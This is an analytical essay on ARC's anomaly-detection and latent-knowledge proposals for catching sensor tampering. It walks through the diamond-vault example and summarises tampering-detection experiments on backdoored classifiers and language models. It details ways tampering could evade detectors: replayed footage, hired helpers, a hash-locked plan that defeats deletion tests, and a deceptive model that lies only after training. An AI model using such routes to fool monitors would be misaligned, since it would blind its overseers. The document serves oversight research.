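Christiano considers three reasons the diamond can appear safe: nobody tries to steal it, somebody tries and the vault stops them, or somebody tampers with the sensors. Suppose these account for 0.90, 0.0999 and 0.0001 of the predictor's safe-looking forecasts, and let ε be 0.001. A plausibly good set of reasons must account for at least 0.999. The full set does, and so does the set without tampering, which accounts for 0.9999. Any set without stopped thefts accounts for at most 0.9001, and any set without the cases where nobody tries accounts for at most 0.1. So tampering is the only reason the algorithm can leave out.

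| What happens tonight | Reason inside the predictor | Explained by all three reasons | Explained without tampering | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody comes | No theft attempt | Yes | Yes | Pass |
| The vault stops a robber | Theft stopped | Yes | Yes | Pass |
| The plan slides a photograph in front of the lens | Tampering | Yes | No | Flag |
| A thief the predictor doesn't represent replays old footage | No theft attempt | Yes | Yes | Pass |

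The algorithm catches the photograph as intended. It misses the replay because the predictor's forecast relies on nobody trying to steal the diamond. This is the most common reason for the forecast, and the algorithm cannot leave it out. The entry in the second column describes the predictor's computation, but on the night of the replay it is false as a description of the vault.

A larger tolerance doesn't help. To leave out the quiet nights, ε would have to be at least 0.90, and the algorithm would then flag every quiet night as well. We also can't divide the first reason into smaller parts and leave out only the part that applies to the replay, because the predictor does nothing on that night that it doesn't also do on quiet ones. Christiano also warns against choosing parts too freely. He wants the choice to resemble picking terms from a sum rather than training a classifier that can cherry-pick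 cases as good or bad. A classifier that could single out individual nights might exclude the night of the replay, but there would be just as much reason to exclude any other quiet night.

The tolerance can also cause false alarms when it is large enough for the algorithm to leave out a legitimate reason for the forecasts. If stopped thefts accounted for only 0.0005 of the forecasts and tampering for 0.0001, quiet nights would account for the other 0.9994, and the algorithm could leave out both stopped thefts and tampering. It would then flag a clever defence of the diamond along with the photograph. Christiano regards this as a serious problem because people want an AI system that can defend the diamond in new ways. In his extreme case, ε is one in a billion and the forecasts rest on a billion equally common kinds of object permanence. The algorithm can leave out any one of them, so it can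 flag an ordinary night. Collecting cleaner data or choosing a smaller ε can reduce these false alarms, but neither changes the result for the replay.

### Tampering inside the trusted set

The algorithm assumes that tampering is rare in the trusted set. If people are wrong about this, the consequences depend on whether the predictor represented the tampering they missed.

In a trusted set of 10,000 nights with the same proportions as before, the predictor's reason is "no theft attempt" on 9,000 nights, "theft stopped" on 999 and "tampering" on one. Suppose first that a plan had faked the picture on 50 of the 9,000 nights, and that the predictor represented the fake but nobody who checked the set noticed. The three reasons then have shares of 0.895, 0.0999 and 0.0051. With ε at 0.001, the algorithm can no longer leave out tampering, so it passes the photograph. Raising ε to 0.01 fixes this,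 because the algorithm can then leave out tampering but not stopped thefts, so it flags the photograph again.

Suppose instead that thieves replayed old footage on 90 of the 9,000 nights and that the predictor represented none of it. The shares of the three reasons remain 0.90, 0.0999 and 0.0001, because the predictor's reason on those 90 nights was still that nobody tried to steal the diamond. Any ε that excludes the 90 nights with thefts also excludes the 8,910 nights without them.

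*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* tested detection with a trusted set that contained some of the behaviour it was supposed to exclude. The test used an image classifier with a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes the classifier give an answer chosen by an attacker. The detection score is the probability that an image with the pattern looks more anomalous than a clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a clean trusted set, the version of the method that compares an image with each class of trusted images scored 0.997. Its score fell to 0.878 when 5% of the trusted images contained the pattern. A simpler version that averages over the whole trusted set fell from 0.984 to 0.931.

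When the 5% contained a different attacker's pattern, the scores barely changed. The researchers explain that those images trigger a different mechanism in the classifier, so they don't make the pattern under test look normal. In this experiment, contamination harmed detection to the extent that the network processed the trusted images in the same abnormal way as the test images.

The hidden pattern is in the input and changes the output, so the network represents it in the relevant sense. The moderate losses in these tests are therefore no reassurance about tampering that the network does not represent. The paper calls for trusted examples in which people can trust the underlying mechanisms as well as the outputs. The 90 replay nights meet that requirement, because the predictor worked normally on all of them and only the belief that the diamond was safe was false.

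A larger trusted set doesn't solve this either. In Filan's interview, Xu considers a million samples in which an AI system never does anything bad. He argues that the system's rate of bad behaviour then can't be much more than one in a million, because otherwise somebody would have seen it. If new situations come from the same source, a detector can also flag anything that didn't appear in the samples, with an expected false alarm rate of about one in a million.

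Xu assumes that the clean set is clean and says that people may dispute this. His estimate of the rate of bad behaviour depends on it being something people would notice. A million nights without a noticed replay are equally consistent with nobody ever replaying footage and with thieves doing so every hundredth night. In the second case, flagging anything new doesn't catch the next replay, because nothing in the predictor's computation is new that night.

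### Comparing two sensors inside the model

To stop the algorithm from flagging new ways of defending the diamond, Christiano proposes adding a second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond, and looking for the earliest point at which the causal histories of the two readings overlap. If nobody comes, or if the vault stops a robber, the safe diamond causes both the normal picture and the normal weight. If a robber fakes both readings, their common cause is the robber rather than the safe diamond.

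The refined algorithm again looks for a plausibly good part of the explanation that accounts for as little as possible of the new forecast. It adds the condition that this part must explain the camera reading and the plate reading separately, though it need not explain why they agree. If a robber fakes both readings, the algorithm can keep the links from the robber to each reading and leave out how he makes them agree. The agreement is then unexplained, so the algorithm flags the forecast. If a new defence protects the diamond, the algorithm has to keep the link from the defence to the safe diamond to explain each reading, and this link also explains why the readings agree. Christiano and his colleagues had mostly set the idea aside until they knew more about how explanations work.

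The proposal traces causal histories through the predictor's computation. Suppose the thief replays old footage and leaves a stone of the same weight as the diamond on the plate, and the predictor represents neither act. In the vault, the picture comes from the recorder and the weight from the stone, and both trace back to the thief. But the predictor computes both forecasts from its representation of an untouched diamond, so their histories meet where they should and the algorithm accepts the forecast. The result would be the same with a hundred sensors if the thief tampered with the readings of all of them and the predictor represented none of the tampering.

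More sensors make the thief's job harder. If he forgets about the plate, it will register an empty pedestal, and the predictor's forecast of the weight will be wrong. But this evidence comes from the plate, after the forecast. Comparing the two forecasts inside the predictor beforehand would not have revealed the error.

### Kumar's objection and Christiano's request for a case

In the comments under the Alignment Research Center's post, Kumar doubted that the method would always catch a missing diamond. He distinguished two explanations of why the predictor forecasts a safe-looking diamond on the training examples. The first, ɸ, refers to the world: there was a diamond in the vault, the cameras worked, and the predictor predicts such things well. The second, π, refers to the predictor's circuits. Kumar pointed out that π might still explain the forecast on a new input where ɸ no longer holds.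 The detector would then report the normal reason even though the diamond was gone.

Kumar's examples involve a mismatch between the predictor's concepts and ours. π's apparent object permanence might be a group of circuits that behaves like object permanence on the training examples but fails elsewhere. Or π might depend on an alien concept that resembles "diamond" but that people would reject if they understood it. Vikrant Varma's variant adds a very capable AI robber that exploits the difference between the predictor's notion of object permanence and one that people would accept.

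Christiano replied that such a scenario didn't seem possible to him, though he was keen to see an example. He argued in part that the algorithm doesn't depend on a single π. It considers every part of π that accounts for the training behaviour, so it doesn't matter if some explanation covers both the training examples and the theft, as long as another covers only the training examples.

He used the same idea to answer a second example from Varma, in which a deceptive model decides on each input whether to tell the truth. During training, it always decides to tell the truth. An explanation that fixes the decision at "tell the truth" accounts for all the training behaviour but not for the first lie, so the algorithm flags the lie.

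Christiano then asked for a concrete case, starting with what happens in the world to make the diamond look undisturbed. He also asked whether people could describe the event in their own terms, and what kind of circuit and explanation would naturally cover both ordinary object permanence and the new trick. He set aside cases where the predictor was wrong and the diamond would not appear undisturbed.

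A thief could steal the diamond and play old footage into the camera's line, which is tampering that anyone can understand. The predictor correctly forecasts that the diamond will appear undisturbed, so this isn't one of the wrong forecasts that Christiano set aside. π applies, but ɸ fails because the camera isn't showing the room. The predictor may understand object permanence exactly as we do, and its only mistake is assuming that nobody will interfere. Checking every part of π doesn't help, because any part that explains the forecast on ordinary nights also explains it on the night of the theft. Unlike the deceptive model, this predictor makes no decision that changes when the theft happens.

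The case fits the last part of Christiano's request less well. He asked for an explanation that covers both object permanence and the new trick, but π explains only why the predictor forecast a diamond. The camera showed one because of the recorder. He could fairly answer that he meant predictors that foresee the trick and handle it with their ordinary circuits. The replay is a counterexample to the claim that the diamond must be safe whenever the normal explanation applies, but not to his weaker claim, elsewhere in the same discussion, that a model doesn't know anything strange is happening if every explanation of its training behaviour still applies.

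The post switches between these two claims. It suggests that a robber may be fundamentally unable to steal the diamond and keep it on camera "for the normal reason", and that if he did manage it, we might as well define what he did as not stealing the diamond. This is plausible if "reason" means the cause of the camera's picture, because a recording is not a normal cause. But the algorithm tests the reason for the predictor's forecast, which matches the picture's cause when the predictor represents how the picture will come about. In the replay case, the predictor forecasts the picture for the normal reason even though a recording produces it, so the proposed definition would count an actual theft as no theft.

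Varma's robber is harder to assess without more detail. Suppose he swaps the diamond for a copy, and the predictor's concept treats the copy as the same object. If the predictor represents the swap as an event that leads to its forecast, the algorithm can leave that event out of the explanation, and Christiano's method might catch the robber despite the alien concept. If the swap makes no difference to the predictor's computation, the method will miss it, but the alien concept isn't needed for that failure. The remaining possibility is that the predictor represents the swap through the same circuits it uses for undisturbed diamonds, so no part of the explanation separates the two. Christiano was asking for this kind of example, and neither Kumar nor Varma described one in enough detail to test.

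## Tampering that the model represents only in part

A predictor can represent some of what a tamperer does and leave out the rest. It may assign some probability to a hidden theft without representing any way of carrying one out. Or it may represent that a plan involves hiring a guard firm, but nothing about how the firm works. The parts that the predictor represents then determine what a detector can find.

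### Adversaries expected only in general

Near the end of their 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues discuss how an AI system could protect people from a skilled manipulator. They imagine a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible to exist. The marketer chooses a ten-second advertisement so well that a viewer decides, five years later, to spend their life making paperclips. The viewer can review their own reasoning and find nothing wrong with it.

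The defence they suggest relies on such outcomes being rare. The viewer could have watched many other advertisements that seemed just as harmless beforehand, and would still have thought the paperclip project a bad idea after almost any of them. An AI that could predict these alternatives would notice that the actual outcome was unusual, even if it didn't understand how the advertisement worked. To protect people from an attacker, it would also have to consider what else the attacker might have done.

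An AI that is oblivious to the possibility of an attacker can't do this. But Christiano and colleagues think the most likely case may be an AI that reasons about the attacker only in general terms. It accounts for the attacker's existence and rough goals, but can't work through any of the particular actions the attacker considered. The researchers hope that the same general reasoning would let the AI predict what would have happened otherwise, which they call plausible but far from certain. Comparing alternatives is fairly easy when the AI itself lists many actions and predicts the result of each, but much harder when another agent chooses the action.

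A predictor might expect a capable gang to take the diamond and keep the picture normal, without representing a recorder, a cable or any other means of doing it. Similarly, a beginner playing chess against Magnus Carlsen can predict that Carlsen will win without being able to predict his next move.

Suppose the evening's footage shows a police notice about such a gang. The predictor assigns a probability of 0.95 to the diamond staying safe, 0.04 to the gang stealing it and somehow hiding the theft, and 0.01 to a theft that the camera shows. It assigns 0.99 to the camera showing the diamond, as it would on a quiet night. But about 4% of that forecast now depends on tampering, compared with perhaps 0.01% on a quiet night. A detector that compares reasons could find this difference. An honest reporter could also usefully tell the owner that the diamond has a 5% chance of being stolen.

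The detector can't tell which nights with a notice have a hidden theft unless something else in the input distinguishes them. The owner might still find the warning useful, because they could post a guard on every night with a notice.

The probabilities may also be wrong, and camera data won't necessarily correct them. A predictor that gave 0.80 to the diamond being safe and 0.19 to a hidden theft would forecast the camera equally well, since the two numbers again add up to 0.99. The predictor has to learn how to divide the 0.99 from other evidence, such as written accounts of burglaries or fakes that went wrong. Even an honest report of the predictor's estimate would therefore give a probability that training on camera data had not tested.

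Even so, the reporter can use a general expectation. Christiano and colleagues say that the version of ELK they aim for would not let people determine whether an event they don't understand is random noise or the result of a clever plan. It should still let them distinguish people who are safe for reasons nobody understands from people who are dead but appear happy on camera. If the predictor has an estimate of whether the diamond is in the vault, the reporter can report that estimate without explaining how the gang hides the theft.

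### Tampering by a hired helper

A plan can also involve getting others to do the tampering, for example by hiring technicians or building a second AI. The predictor receives the planned actions, so its input includes the hiring or building, but those actions may provide little information about what the technicians or the AI will do.

In an extreme case, the plan builds an AI that is more capable than the predictor. The predictor can't predict what this AI will do, but it can predict that every sensor will keep showing what it would have shown if the vault had done nothing. From then on, the real diamond's position doesn't affect any reading. An efficient predictor might stop tracking it and reuse the variable for the diamond in the picture. A direct translator that looked up "the diamond" would then report that it was on the pedestal, wherever the real one was.

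This shortcut keeps the forecasts accurate only if the false picture lasts. If the second AI might switch it off, the forecasts would again depend on where the real diamond is. So a predictor with a sound basis for the shortcut probably represents something about the second AI's control over the sensors, and an honest reporter could answer a question about that if someone asked it. The owner would start with "Is the diamond in the vault?", then ask "Is the camera showing the room?" and then "Does this plan build an AI that could tamper with the sensors?" Each question is further from what the owner wanted to know, and nobody has shown that the third would always be enough.

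In the comments on the 2021 report, Christiano argued that a helper makes the problem harder but also gives people more to work with, because the model has to reason about the helper's own reasoning. He described two ways in which this might go:

- The model may follow the helper's reasoning in detail. Its computation then contains a version of the helper's beliefs about what is going on, and it relies on those beliefs for its forecast. People could try to elicit them with whatever method they use for the model's own beliefs.
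- The model may reason about the helper only abstractly. People could treat this as a shortcut to the conclusions that the detailed reasoning would have reached, and train the model to give the answers it would have given if it had reasoned explicitly.

He added that the case of a single AI probably needs the same treatment. An AI usually won't work through all its own future actions when it makes a plan, so it has to reason about its future self abstractly, much as it reasons about other AIs.

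The detailed case looks promising when the helper is a second AI that loops the footage and the model simulates it doing so, because the simulation then includes both the theft and the loop. The abstract case depends on whether the model also represents the details that its shortcut leaves out. If it represents the technicians' tools, habits and debts, those details could perhaps be used to explain why their customers always see a diamond on the screen. If it represents only the fact that they always do, it contains no fuller explanation. Christiano allowed for this by limiting his hope to what the model can figure out.

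If no plan in the trusted set had hired anyone, a detector that compares reasons would flag the technicians, but it would also flag technicians who had come to repair the lock. People could instead watch for delegation itself. Christiano points out elsewhere that many tampering plans are frightening only because they create another agent to do the tampering, and that people can supervise actions closely for signs of this. They might also ask AI systems they trust to send out helpers to defend the sensors. Neither measure requires the predictor to represent what a hired tamperer will do, but an owner who rejected every plan involving other people would lose many good ones.

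### A model that mistakes tampering for success

A model might also represent the actions that lead to tampering but represent them as an honest way of protecting the diamond. Christiano discussed this possibility in the comments on the 2021 report with someone who had proposed measuring how far each state in the machine's model of the world is from the states in a human's model. The system would raise a warning about states far from everything in the human's model, or penalise plans that led to them.

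The proposal compares the two models' predictions. Let h be a state in the human's model and m a state in the machine's. One version of the distance is

d(h, m) = maxₐ [ D(h, m, a) + γ · E d(h′, m′) ].

D measures how much the two models disagree about what the sensors will show after action a. The next states are h′ and m′, E averages over them, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later disagreements less weight. An imaginary adversary chooses the sequence of actions to make the two models disagree as much as possible.

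Christiano replied with a counterexample. Suppose somebody has connected the camera and the actuators to a box that simulates the human's model and sends its predictions to the camera. Whatever action the adversary picks, the sensors show what the human's model predicts. The distance is zero, so the tampered state gets the same score as the state in which everything is fine.

The commenter agreed about the distance but doubted that this was a failure to elicit anything, because a machine model with this property works exactly like one that believes the tampered state is the good state, and so contains no latent knowledge of the difference. The commenter also argued that a model that reasoned correctly would allow for somebody removing the box, and so would give a higher probability to sudden changes in what the sensors show. That would make the two states distinguishable again. Christiano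 generally agreed that tampering that never leaves any sign is pretty unrealistic, and that more realistic kinds should be much easier to catch.

But he thought the model could know about the tampering in another sense. It had brought about the tampered state, and it had reasoned about how the tampering works to predict that its actions would lead there. He also explained that a planner would choose such a state because doing the job properly gets harder as the tasks become more ambitious, while corrupting the sensors stays about as hard.

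The commenter answered that only some models would reason this way. A model might wrongly treat tampering as a step towards the good state, and have no separate state for a room with corrupted sensors. If a present-day robot trained by trial and error tampered with sensors, the commenter would probably describe it as believing that the tampering had led to the good outcome.

Christiano accepted that some models could make this mistake, but argued that planning with them could not produce successful tampering, because the details that decide whether tampering succeeds are different from those that decide whether an honest plan succeeds. He conceded that such a model also couldn't be expected to defend the sensors against tampering. He didn't consider this a big problem, though he said he might well be missing something.

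He later used the same reasoning in a discussion of tampering by "etheric interference", an invented physical effect that nobody knows about and that never shows up in the data. He wasn't worried about it, because the AI can't predict that an action will corrupt the sensors this way and so won't select actions that do. His concern was tampering that the AI can predict with the same physics or ways of reasoning that it learned in training.

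Suppose a fake works only if the plan taps the right one of ten cables, uses the right one of ten frame rates and starts the recording at the right one of 100 moments. Only one combination in 10,000 succeeds. If the predictor represents the whole procedure as a way of tightening a lock, its forecast won't change with the frame rate or the starting moment. Nothing then steers the planner toward the combination that works, and its plans will almost always produce a visibly broken picture. If the planner repeatedly finds the working combination, the predictor's forecasts must depend on all three choices, so something in the computation tracks them that a detector could look for.

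The argument takes for granted that the plan has to contain these details. When the plan hires somebody, the helper can supply them.

### Choosing a guard firm by its record

Suppose the planner can hire one of five firms to guard the diamond for a night. The predictor has seen many past nights with each firm, but only through the camera. Firm F fakes the feed when it fails to protect the diamond, and the other four firms never fake anything. With invented numbers, the results out of every 100 nights are as follows.

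| What happened | Firm F | Each other firm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diamond safe, diamond on camera | 60 | 90 |
| Diamond stolen, faked diamond on camera | 39 | 0 |
| Diamond stolen, empty pedestal on camera | 1 | 10 |

The predictor learns that plans to hire F lead to a diamond on camera in 99% of cases, and that plans to hire another firm do so in 90%. It can learn this without representing any fakery. The planner picks F because its percentage is higher. Thefts then rise from 10 to 40 per 100 nights, while the number that the owner can see falls from 10 to one.

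Planning with a mistaken model can still lead to successful tampering, because F's staff choose the cable, the frame rate and the starting moment, and the planner only has to choose the firm. Even a planner that picked at random would hire F one time in five, compared with one chance in 10,000 of getting the fake right itself.

Christiano came close to this point when he considered making sensors so robust that nobody could corrupt them by accident. He noted that building an outside agent that tries to tamper would always remain a simple action. However robust the sensors are, the chance of tampering by accident can't fall below the chance of taking that action. He still saw a possible way out. The outside agent must tamper deliberately, so there should be an efficient procedure that distinguishes its tampering from honest work. In the case of F, that procedure would have to use what F's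 employees know, and the predictor contains none of that knowledge.

The example also depends on F's history. On the first night that anyone considers hiring F, the predictor has no record of it and no reason to rank it above the others. The predictor must first train on a run of F's fakes that nobody noticed. Christiano's reply therefore still holds for a planner that would have to invent a trick by itself, but not when somebody else has already used the trick many times and the camera recorded each use as a success.

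It is harder to decide whether the predictor represents the tampering. Its computation includes a feature for "the plan hires F", which raises the forecast from 0.90 to 0.99 only because F fakes pictures. Without the faking, F would show a diamond on only 60 nights in 100. In this respect, the feature comes closer to the informal criteria for knowledge than the temperature feature, which improved the forecasts for reasons unrelated to theft.

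But suppose an honest F had kept the diamond safe on 99 nights in 100. The camera data would have been the same, so training would have produced the same weights. Anything a reporter or a detector found in the predictor would fit an honest F equally well. The predictor has learned a consequence of the fakery but does not represent the fakery as different from success, so it has no latent knowledge of the fakery to elicit.

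The trusted set does not reliably help here. Suppose F guarded 100 of 1,000 nights, and the trusted set consists of the nights that showed a diamond, 99 with F and 810 with other firms. F then accounts for about 11% of the set, so a detector that discards only rare reasons will keep F's, and a new plan that hires F will pass. If the trusted set contained no nights with F, the detector might flag the first plan to hire F, but it would flag a plan to hire a new, honest firm for the same reason.

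A predictor with slightly more information can even learn when the fakes work. Suppose the fakes travel over the building's network, which is down for scheduled maintenance on 2.5% of nights. On those nights every theft under F is visible, so the camera shows a diamond only 60% of the time. On all other nights it always shows one. Across all nights, the camera still shows a diamond 99% of the time.

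If the predictor's input includes the maintenance schedule, the best forecast for F is 0.60 on maintenance nights and 1 on the rest. Using both numbers lowers the average loss for plans that hire F from about 0.056 to 0.017, so training favours a predictor that does this. Such a predictor has learned one of the details that decide whether the tampering works, purely from a correlation. The planner will now hire an honest firm on maintenance nights, when the honest firm's 0.90 is higher than F's 0.60, and F whenever its fakes will succeed.

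Someone who examined this predictor might notice that F's results depend on the network while the other firms' results don't. This is a clue to tampering that was missing from the first version of the predictor. But the dependence could also be innocent, because F's alarms might run over the network. To tell which it is, the person would have to find out how F operates.

In the exchange with Christiano, the commenter raised the possibility that earlier versions of a predictor distinguished a tampered state from a good one, even if the finished model treats them alike. If so, people could query copies saved during training. The predictor in the example might once have had separate variables for "F protected the diamond" and "F faked the picture", then merged them because the difference never improved a forecast.

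The Alignment Research Center also plans to monitor training, but for another reason. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from the finished code beyond what it does. If a network's weights could hide an algorithm in the same way, researchers would need to notice its structure while training was adding it. Watching the training helps the guard firm only if some version of the model distinguished protection from fakery, and nothing in camera data alone would lead training to produce such a version.

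### Deleting parts of a plan

Detectors that look for unusual reasons also tend to flag new plans that involve no tampering. A former researcher on ARC's theory team gives the example of a robber who sends in a swarm of tiny robots. The vault's AI builds its own swarm, which shoots down the robber's robots as they carry the diamond off, and the diamond drops back into place. Nothing like this happened in the trusted set, but the diamond is safe. The researcher doubts that any boundary would classify this rescue as normal and sensor tampering as abnormal.

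ARC responded by looking for a feature specific to tampering. Half-finished tampering tends to leave sensors that contradict one another, whereas a half-finished attempt to protect the diamond just leaves it unprotected.

The Alignment Research Center's post on mechanistic anomaly detection illustrates the idea with a test problem set in a small grid world with walls, a diamond, and rocks of various colours and weights. The diamond starts on a plate that reports the weight of whatever is on it. Two cameras each report the colour of the object in front of them. A robot can push the diamond and the rocks. After 200 steps, a robber wakes up and tries to push the diamond off the edge of the world. The predictor receives the starting position and the robot's actions, and forecasts the three sensors' readings at every step.

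One plan uses rocks to wall the robber in. If we delete the push that closes the wall, the robber gets out and takes the diamond. Both cameras and the plate then register the loss, so the readings are bad but consistent. Another plan puts a diamond-coloured rock in front of each camera and later moves a rock of the right weight onto the plate. If we delete the push that moves the second coloured rock, the first camera detects the colour of a diamond and the second doesn't.

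The proposal treats a plan as tampering if there is at least one subset of its actions for which the predictor forecasts inconsistent readings when the robot carries out only those actions. The result depends on what counts as one action. If we deleted single steps of the robot's path instead of whole pushes, every later movement would start from the wrong square, and the robot might accidentally push a rock in front of a camera while following part of an honest plan.

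Nobody knows how to make the deletions in a principled way for the powerful systems that the proposal is meant for. The plan may be in an internal code that nobody can read, so people couldn't simply cross out sentences as they could if it were written in English. Cruder methods include making random changes to the plan or adding noise to the AI's activations, which researchers sometimes call "getting the AI drunk". The former ARC researcher, who considers the proposal clever overall, expects that such methods could still reveal something.

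The number of subsets could be another obstacle. A plan with 50 actions has 2⁵⁰ subsets, or about 10¹⁵. Deleting one or two actions at a time requires only 1,275 forecasts but could miss tampering that shows up only when more actions are deleted. The researcher isn't very worried about this, because an efficient search might find the subsets that reveal tampering without trying them all.

Some plans might fail completely if any action is missing. Christiano describes an extreme example when discussing the related idea of recognising hidden tampering by its similarity to visible tampering. The AI first computes a hash of its next 50,000 actions, a short code that changes if any of them changes. It then installs a device that cuts the power to its motors unless its actions match the hash. Deleting a later action now prevents the tampering altogether instead of leaving it half done, so the sensors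 don't contradict one another.

Hired tamperers can escape the test in a similar way, without any such device. Suppose the plan contains a single instruction to hire technicians, who then fake both cameras so that both show a diamond. If the instruction is removed, nobody protects the diamond or touches the cameras, and both show an empty pedestal. No subset of the plan's actions leads the technicians to fake only one camera, because they chose to fake both and that choice isn't a separate action in the plan.

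The table compares this with a few other plans. Each row gives the deletion most likely to expose a contradiction.

| Plan | What we delete | Camera 1 | Camera 2 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lock the robber out | The lock | Empty | Empty | Pass |
| Put a fake in front of each camera | The second fake | Diamond | Empty | Flag |
| Hire technicians who fake both cameras | The hiring | Empty | Empty | Pass |
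| Guard the diamond and both cameras against a robber who tampers | The guards on the diamond and camera 2 | Empty | Diamond | Flag |

We might handle the case of the technicians by deleting parts of the explanation instead of parts of the plan. The explanation for the predictor's forecast of a diamond might include "the technicians will fake camera 1" and "the technicians will fake camera 2". If we removed only the second, the forecast would become inconsistent, as it does when the robot pushes the rocks itself.

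This could work if the predictor represents the technicians' work in that much detail. If it represents the work only in general terms, its reason may be only that "the technicians will keep the picture normal", in which case there is no second half to remove. For firm F, the predictor has only a success rate. Removing that leaves it with no basis for a forecast about F, but doesn't make the cameras disagree.

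It is also unclear what a deletion would do to an honest explanation. The former ARC researcher points out that a diamond stays on its pedestal partly because gravity is constant, and does not know whether the forecast would still be coherent without that fact. If it wouldn't, the test would flag every plan in which the diamond stays put.

The last row of the table shows an honest plan failing the test. Suppose a robber wants to steal the diamond and hide the theft by faking every camera he can reach. The vault's AI protects the diamond and both cameras, and the full plan works. If we delete only the protection for camera 2, the robber fakes that camera, but the diamond is still on its pedestal and the two pictures agree. If we also delete the protection for the diamond, he takes it, and camera 1 shows an empty pedestal while camera 2 shows a fake diamond. The test flags the plan because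 the AI defended the sensors, and an honest AI has more reason to defend them when the robber is better equipped.

ARC acknowledges this weakness and has not proposed a solution. The predictor in this case does represent the robber's tampering, so its computation contains the information that he, not the AI, faked camera 2. The test doesn't use that information because it uses only the forecast readings. To use the information, people would have to trace the contradiction back through the reasons for the forecast to the agent responsible, which again requires a method for explaining forecasts.

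## What experiments on tampering detection have tested

Researchers have tested tampering detectors on real networks, even though a theory of explanations is not yet available. The same method often did very well on one task and no better than guessing on another. In all the main experiments, the model's input contained either the tampering itself or the cue that changed the model's behaviour. The scores therefore measure how well detectors find something the model could have represented, and don't cover tampering that leaves no trace in the input.

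### The measurement tampering benchmark

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four text datasets built at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Each example has a text, several yes-or-no measurements, and a true outcome that the measurements are supposed to indicate. A language model learns to predict the measurements, including the faked ones, from the text. The researchers then try to use this model to detect the fakes without using the true outcomes.

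In the dataset closest to the SmartVault, the text is a short Python program. It creates a list called a vault containing a diamond object, then runs code for a "protector" and a "robber". Three print statements report the vault's greatest shine, its greatest hardness and its contents. In one example of tampering, the protector's code overrides the functions that report shine and contents, and the robber's code removes the diamond, leaving a rock of the same hardness. All three measurements then indicate a diamond.

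| Dataset | True outcome | Measurements | Source of the fakes | Predictor's AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diamond in a vault | The diamond is still in the list | Shine, hardness, printed contents | Code adds decoys or overrides functions | 0.97 |
| Generated stories | An AI in the story meets its profit target | Bank's website, call to the bank, transactions | The AI plans to deceive the auditor | 0.92 |
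| Text properties | A text meets the last condition on a list | Positive emotions, predictions, a film reference | Other conditions trigger similar edits | 0.84 |
| Function correctness | A program does what its description asks | Results of test cases | A wrong program passes its tests | 0.77 |

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen example of one kind gets a higher score than a randomly chosen example of the other kind. In the table, the two kinds are positive and negative measurements. For the detectors, they are real successes and fakes in which every measurement is positive. An AUROC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

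The diamond dataset has 5,000 trusted programs, on which the measurements match the truth, and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 10% are complete fakes and 40% are real successes. One baseline trains a model to recognize success on the trusted programs and relies on this generalizing to the untrusted ones. Another trains a model to predict the measurements on all the programs and treats less confident predictions as more suspicious.

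The most successful method overall, "probing for evidence of tampering", uses examples in which the measurements contradict one another. It trains a probe to distinguish these partly failed fakes from trusted examples, in the hope that successful fakes will resemble the failed ones inside the model. This method scored 0.93 on the diamond programs. A probe trained to separate trusted successes from all untrusted apparent successes scored 0.91. A third method, exclusion fine-tuning, retrains the model to predict whether every measurement will be positive, but leaves out the untrusted examples in which they all were, because those might be fakes. It scored 0.89, but Roger and colleagues doubt that it worked for the reason they expected, because a simpler version without one of its main components scored 0.90.

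The paper used probes trained on the true outcomes as a ceiling. It is inconsistent about how close the other methods came. According to its discussion, some almost matched the ceiling on the diamond programs and the stories, but according to its results section, none came close on either. On the stories, the ceiling was nearly perfect and the probing methods beat the baselines, but some probes trained on the trusted set scored well below 0.5, which means they tended to rank the fakes above the real cases. Two methods beat the baselines on text properties, but none did on function correctness.

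In every dataset, the predictor had access to the tampering. The robber in the vault programs is a third party, but his code is in the predictor's input. In one of the stories, the AI describes how it will forge the bank's website and send the auditor a fraudulent email. Roger and colleagues included the test cases in the function dataset's prompts to make tampering easier to predict, a choice they call very unrealistic. Some stories also have an outsider who interferes with the audit to make the AI look as if it had missed its target, but he also appears in the text.

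The researchers deliberately chose tasks in which a model has to work out the true outcome in order to predict the measurements. They point out that otherwise the predictor might not represent the true outcome at all. They know of no simple test that confirms a dataset has this structure. The ceiling gives partial evidence, because a probe that finds the true outcome shows that the activations contain it. A method that falls short on the stories is therefore missing information that the activations contain. On function correctness, the models predicted both the measurements and the true outcomes poorly, so a low score may just mean that the predictor hadn't worked out whether the program was correct.

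A further test used tricks that were absent from training. The researchers had held out a quarter of the harder actions in each version of the diamond dataset, and the detectors scored about the same on programs that contained these actions. This is encouraging for detecting new tricks by the planner, but the predictor's input still included the code for each one.

How people would set an alarm threshold also depends on whether the predictor represents the tampering. Roger and colleagues fitted two bell curves to the scores of the apparently successful diamond programs, one for the fakes and one for the real successes. They aimed for a threshold that would let 5% of the fakes through, and the two best probes let through 3.8% and 3.5%. If the predictor had represented none of the tampering, the fakes would have had the same distribution of scores as the real successes, so there would have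 been no separate curve for the fakes.

The researchers also warn that looking for failed tampering doesn't work when other actors interfere with the measurements, for the same reason that the deletion test flagged an honest defence of the cameras.

### Models with two ways of answering

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested detectors on versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B trained to answer correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 "Alice-like" names, and to follow a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 "Bob-like" names. The trusted set contained only easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The detectors had to pick out the prompts with Bob-like names among hard questions with other names.

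The researchers gave the detectors several kinds of information from inside the models:

- activations from different layers
- estimates of how much the answer would change if they altered part of the network's activity
- features from sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a larger set of components of which few are active at once
- the response of a probe when they intervened in earlier layers.

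One scoring rule, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far an example lies from the trusted average, allowing for how much the trusted examples vary in each direction. Another, the local outlier factor, checks whether an example lies in a more sparsely populated region than its neighbours. Both use only trusted examples. Other rules could also use the whole unlabelled test set, which corresponds to improving a detector after some anomalies have occurred.

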